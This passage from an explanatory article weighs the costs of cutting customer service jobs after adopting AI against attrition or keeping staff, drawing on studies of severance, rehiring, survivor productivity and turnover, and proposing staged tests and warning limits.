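The $4.8 million counts towards a return on AI only in the first case, where the company could not have made the cut without the AI.

In a worse case, the AI does nothing and requests don't fall. Payroll still drops by the same amount, but nearly a third of the work is left undone.

Keeping everyone raises spending by $800,000 a year, so it creates no budget room. An executive who needs cash within months may therefore prefer the layoff even when keeping everyone would earn more.

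### What severance costs

At $80,000 a year, $20,000 is 13 weeks' pay. Published averages for severance vary widely.

LHH's *How Much Severance Should Companies Pay?* (2026) reports averages of about 3 to 6 weeks of severance from a survey of 600 US leaders. Pave's *Severance Pay* (2026), which covers 204 companies, gives a median starting point of 4 weeks for non-managers and a median maximum of 12. Yet Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Benchmarking Severance in 2025* puts the average for 2024 at 19.3 weeks.

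Much of the gap probably comes from who is included. Executives pull the Challenger average up, and employees without managerial duties got less than 10 weeks. Challenger also got its data from more than 13,000 job seekers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What does a competitive severance package look like?*, whereas LHH asked employers. Severance has also become less generous since then. In LHH's survey, 38% of organizations had reduced it in the past two years.

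So 13 weeks is generous for ordinary employees, but severance is only part of the cost of dismissing someone. Cloudflare (2026) expected its cut of about 1,100 people to cost $105 million to $110 million in cash for notice periods, severance, benefits and related items, or $95,000 to $100,000 per person. In *Building for the future*, the company had promised people who left in May the equivalent of their full base pay until the end of the year. Block's $495 million in restructuring charges comes to about $124,000 per person cut, but that includes shares as well as cash, according to its regulatory filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

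If the company in the example paid $100,000 in severance per person, it would gain only $0.2 million from the layoff before any rehiring. Refilling two of the 30 jobs would turn that gain into a loss. Technology companies pay salaries far above $80,000 a year, so their severance packages are an upper limit for most customer service teams.

A required notice period can add to the cost of a layoff. Pave explains that under a US law, the WARN Act, many employers with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff affecting 50 or more people at one site. The cut of 30 would be too small to require this notice by itself, but it could be part of a larger layoff. Paying 30 people for 60 days when they no longer have useful work would cost about $0.4 million.

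### What it costs to replace someone

The assumed $30,000 for hiring and training is 30% of the new salary. Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, found that filling a skilled job costs about a quarter of a year's salary in Switzerland and a third in Germany. They used company surveys to add up the costs of finding the person, the new employee's lower output while learning the job, and the time colleagues lose helping.

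Using Swiss data, *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) attributes 21% of hiring costs to the search, 26% to disruption for colleagues, and 53% to training and low initial output. A manager who looks only at recruiters' fees would therefore miss about four-fifths of the cost.

American estimates vary more. The Center for American Progress paper *There Are Significant Business Costs to Replacing Employees* reviewed 30 case studies published between 1992 and 2007. The median cost of replacing an employee, excluding executives and doctors, was 21% of salary. But only two of the 11 papers behind these cases counted indirect costs such as errors and lost clients, so the true figure is probably higher. Gallup estimates the cost at 40% of salary for frontline staff, 80% for technical professionals and about 200% for managers.

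Rehiring many people at once also costs more per person. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found that hiring a skilled worker cost Swiss companies 10 to 17 weeks' pay on average, but up to 24 weeks' pay for each additional person as they hired more. On a $100,000 salary, 24 weeks' pay is about $46,000.

In the example, the number of jobs refilled matters more than any of this. When 30% of the jobs (nine) are refilled, raising the cost of each hire from $30,000 to $80,000 lowers the gain from the layoff from $1.43 million to $0.98 million. Refilling 18 jobs instead of nine lowers it to $0.26 million.

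Replacement costs increase the gain from attrition, because a company that stops replacing people who leave avoids 30 hires over two years. At 30% of an $80,000 salary each, that saves $720,000 and brings the gain to $1.52 million. The layoff saves less on hiring, because 21 of the 70 remaining employees would still leave at the usual rate and need replacing. With these savings included, attrition beats the layoff once the company refills a third of the jobs it cut, compared with 46% without them.

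### The effect on people who stay

The calculation so far assumes that the remaining 70 employees work as well as before and don't leave any faster. The best evidence that their work can suffer comes from an experiment by Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*. They set up a real call center in Germany and hired 195 people to carry out a telephone survey in two shifts, a week apart. They then divided the workers into three groups:

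- In one group, nothing changed between the shifts.
- In another, a fifth of the workers did not return, and the rest learned only that there would be fewer staff.
- In the last, the researchers dismissed a randomly chosen fifth and told the rest that this was to save costs.

The workers who knew about the layoffs were 12% less productive than those in the other groups, and there were signs that the quality of their work fell too. Having fewer colleagues made no difference by itself. Workers could not have feared for their own jobs either, because they all knew the work ended after the second shift and were paid at the start of it. The most likely reason is that they thought the layoffs were unfair, although the published version, *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (2020), calls the evidence for this suggestive.

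If the 70 remaining employees in the example became 12% less productive for a year, the company would lose the equivalent of 8.4 people's work, worth $672,000. That is probably too pessimistic for a cut the company can justify, since the researchers chose people at random and measured a single three-and-a-half-hour shift. But employees in an ordinary company may also worry about being next.

In *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow*, Glassdoor economist Martin (2025) estimated the cost over a longer period by studying 304 large layoffs at 197 companies between 2021 and 2025. Ratings from current employees fell by 0.16 stars out of 5 in the first six months and had not fully recovered after two years. Martin put the cost of lower engagement and extra resignations at about 5% of the remaining payroll in the first year, or roughly $0.3 million in the example.

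Most of that estimate depends on an uncertain assumption. The number of current employees who applied for jobs on Glassdoor after writing a review rose by 40%, and Martin assumed that resignations rose by 40% too. But the number of applicants rose because more employees wrote reviews, and each reviewer was about as likely to apply as before. Employees might write reviews after a layoff without being more likely to leave.

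An older study, Trevor and Nyberg's *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (2008), directly measured resignations at companies that had and had not downsized. According to a press release quoted in Managerial Econ's *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008), even companies that had laid off just 0.5% of their staff had a turnover rate of 13%, compared with 10.4% at companies without layoffs. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don’t Break Your Company* cites the study in another common form, that a 1% cut leads to a 31% increase in voluntary turnover. This increase is relative, so from 10.4% it would mean about three more resignations per 100 employees.

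Which employees leave may matter more than how many. LSE published an account of research on 1,620 retail stores, and NACS, the convenience store association, reported some of the results. Within six months of a layoff announcement, attrition rose from 1.5% to about 2% among high performers and barely changed among low performers. In a team of 70, that increase is less than one extra departure, but the person who leaves could be the one who handles the cases the AI can't.

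### Errors, lost customers and unfinished work

If the AI's mistakes cost $400,000 a year, they reduce each plan's two-year result by $0.8 million. The order of the plans stays the same, but attrition no longer produces a gain. A larger staff may catch more of the mistakes, which would favor attrition or keeping everyone.

Customers who leave because of slow service after the layoff reduce the gain from that plan only. If they would have brought in $1 million in profit over the two years, a layoff with 30% rehiring gains just $0.43 million.

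The result also depends on why the company had to refill the jobs. If it refilled nine because the AI can do only 21 people's work, then nine people's work went undone for a year. That cost the company another $720,000, if the work was worth what it paid for it. The AI's limit also makes the other plans worth less. Under attrition, the company has to start replacing leavers once it has 21 vacancies, after about 17 months. If it keeps everyone, the AI frees less time.

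The table shows how each change affects the results, assuming the company refills 30% of the jobs after the layoff. The last column gives the share of freed time that employees must use well for the plan of keeping everyone to match the better of the other two plans.

| Change to the example | Layoff | Attrition | Freed time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.43 million | $0.80 million | 63% |
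| Leaving costs $100,000 per person | −$0.97 million | $0.80 million | 50% |
| Hiring costs $80,000 per refilled job | $0.98 million | $0.80 million | 54% |
| Savings from replacing fewer leavers included | $1.65 million | $1.52 million | 68% |
| Remaining staff 12% less productive for a year | $0.76 million | $0.80 million | 50% |
| $1 million in profit lost after the layoff | $0.43 million | $0.80 million | 50% |
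| AI errors cost $400,000 a year | $0.63 million | $0 | 63% |
| AI can do only 21 people's work | $0.71 million | $0.58 million | 69% |
| Three years instead of two | $2.13 million | $2.40 million | 67% |

The layoff is no longer better than attrition in four of the eight changed rows. The last row matters most for a company that is not short of cash. By the third year, attrition has produced all 30 vacancies without severance, while the company that laid people off is still paying higher salaries for the nine jobs it refilled.

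### Testing before cutting

Many of these inputs are guesses until a company has used the AI on its own work. The company can replace the most important guesses with measurements in five steps.

1. **Record how the team performs now.** For at least three months before introducing the AI, the company records how many requests the team resolves, how many customers have to write again, how many complain or cancel, and what the work costs, including overtime and contractors.
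2. **Test the AI on real requests with all the staff in place.** Employees can correct its mistakes before they reach many customers, and the company can count the hours they spend doing so. If the AI saves 30% of the team's time but checking it takes 8%, it has removed 22% of the work.
3. **Compare the results with a similar team that doesn't have the AI.** If the team with the AI resolves 12% more requests per hour than before, and the other team resolves 5% more, the AI probably accounts for about seven points of the increase.
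4. **Cut in stages.** The company first gives up only as many jobs as the test supports, then measures again.
5. **Decide in advance what would stop or reverse the cut.** Managers who have already announced a saving have a reason to explain bad results away.

A small test can miss a real difference in quality between the AI and employees. Suppose reviewers check 400 answers from each, without knowing which are which, and find mistakes in 5% of both. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the AI could still be noticeably worse. If a mistake is very expensive, the company needs to check thousands of answers.

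Delaying the layoff by three months to run a test costs $600,000 in pay for 30 people. Dismissing someone by mistake and refilling the job a year later costs about $70,000 more than keeping that person: $20,000 in severance, $30,000 for hiring and training, and $20,000 in higher pay. This assumes the work lost while the job was empty was worth as much as the pay saved. The test pays for itself if it prevents at least nine mistaken dismissals out of 30, or fewer if mistakes also drive customers away. A company with strong evidence that its AI works could reasonably run a shorter test.

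Employees who suspect they are training their replacement may leave before the test ends. Companies often pay a bonus to those who stay until their jobs end. Among companies in LHH's survey that set the bonus as a percentage of salary, the average for hourly and other overtime-eligible staff was 13%. That would be $10,400 per person in the example, or about $0.3 million for 30 people.

### One cut or several

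A serious objection to cutting in stages is that employees may spend months wondering who is next. Cloudflare chose a single cut for this reason, according to Quartz (2026), and Dorsey made a similar argument at Block. Martin's data partly support this objection. In the first few months after a repeat layoff, current employees' ratings fell about twice as far as after the first one, although the difference had mostly disappeared by the end of the year.

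A company can avoid much of this harm by using attrition and transfers for the early stages. The team in the example would lose seven or eight people in the first six months anyway. If the AI handles their work well, the company can decide once, with half a year of evidence, whether to lay off any of the others. It can also tell employees at the start when it will decide and what results it will consider.

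### Signs that a cut has gone too far

The limits should be specific enough that nobody can argue about whether the team has crossed them. For the team in the example, once it has shrunk to 70, they might be:

| Warning sign | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who have to write again | 2 points above the comparison team for four weeks | Stop further cuts |
| Overtime and contractors | Hours equal to five full-time employees for a month | Start filling vacancies |
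| Resignations | Seven in a quarter, when two or three are normal | Stop further cuts and find out why people are leaving |
| Cancellations after an answer from the AI | 1 point above cancellations after an answer from an employee | Return that type of request to employees |

Overtime deserves particular attention because it can hide a staff shortage while service still looks normal. It was one of the signs the union pointed to at Commonwealth Bank.

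Limits that are too strict cause false alarms. In a group of 70 people where 15% usually resign each year, chance alone will produce four or more resignations in roughly 25% of quarters, but seven or more in only about 2%. Someone other than the manager who promised the saving should check the limits.
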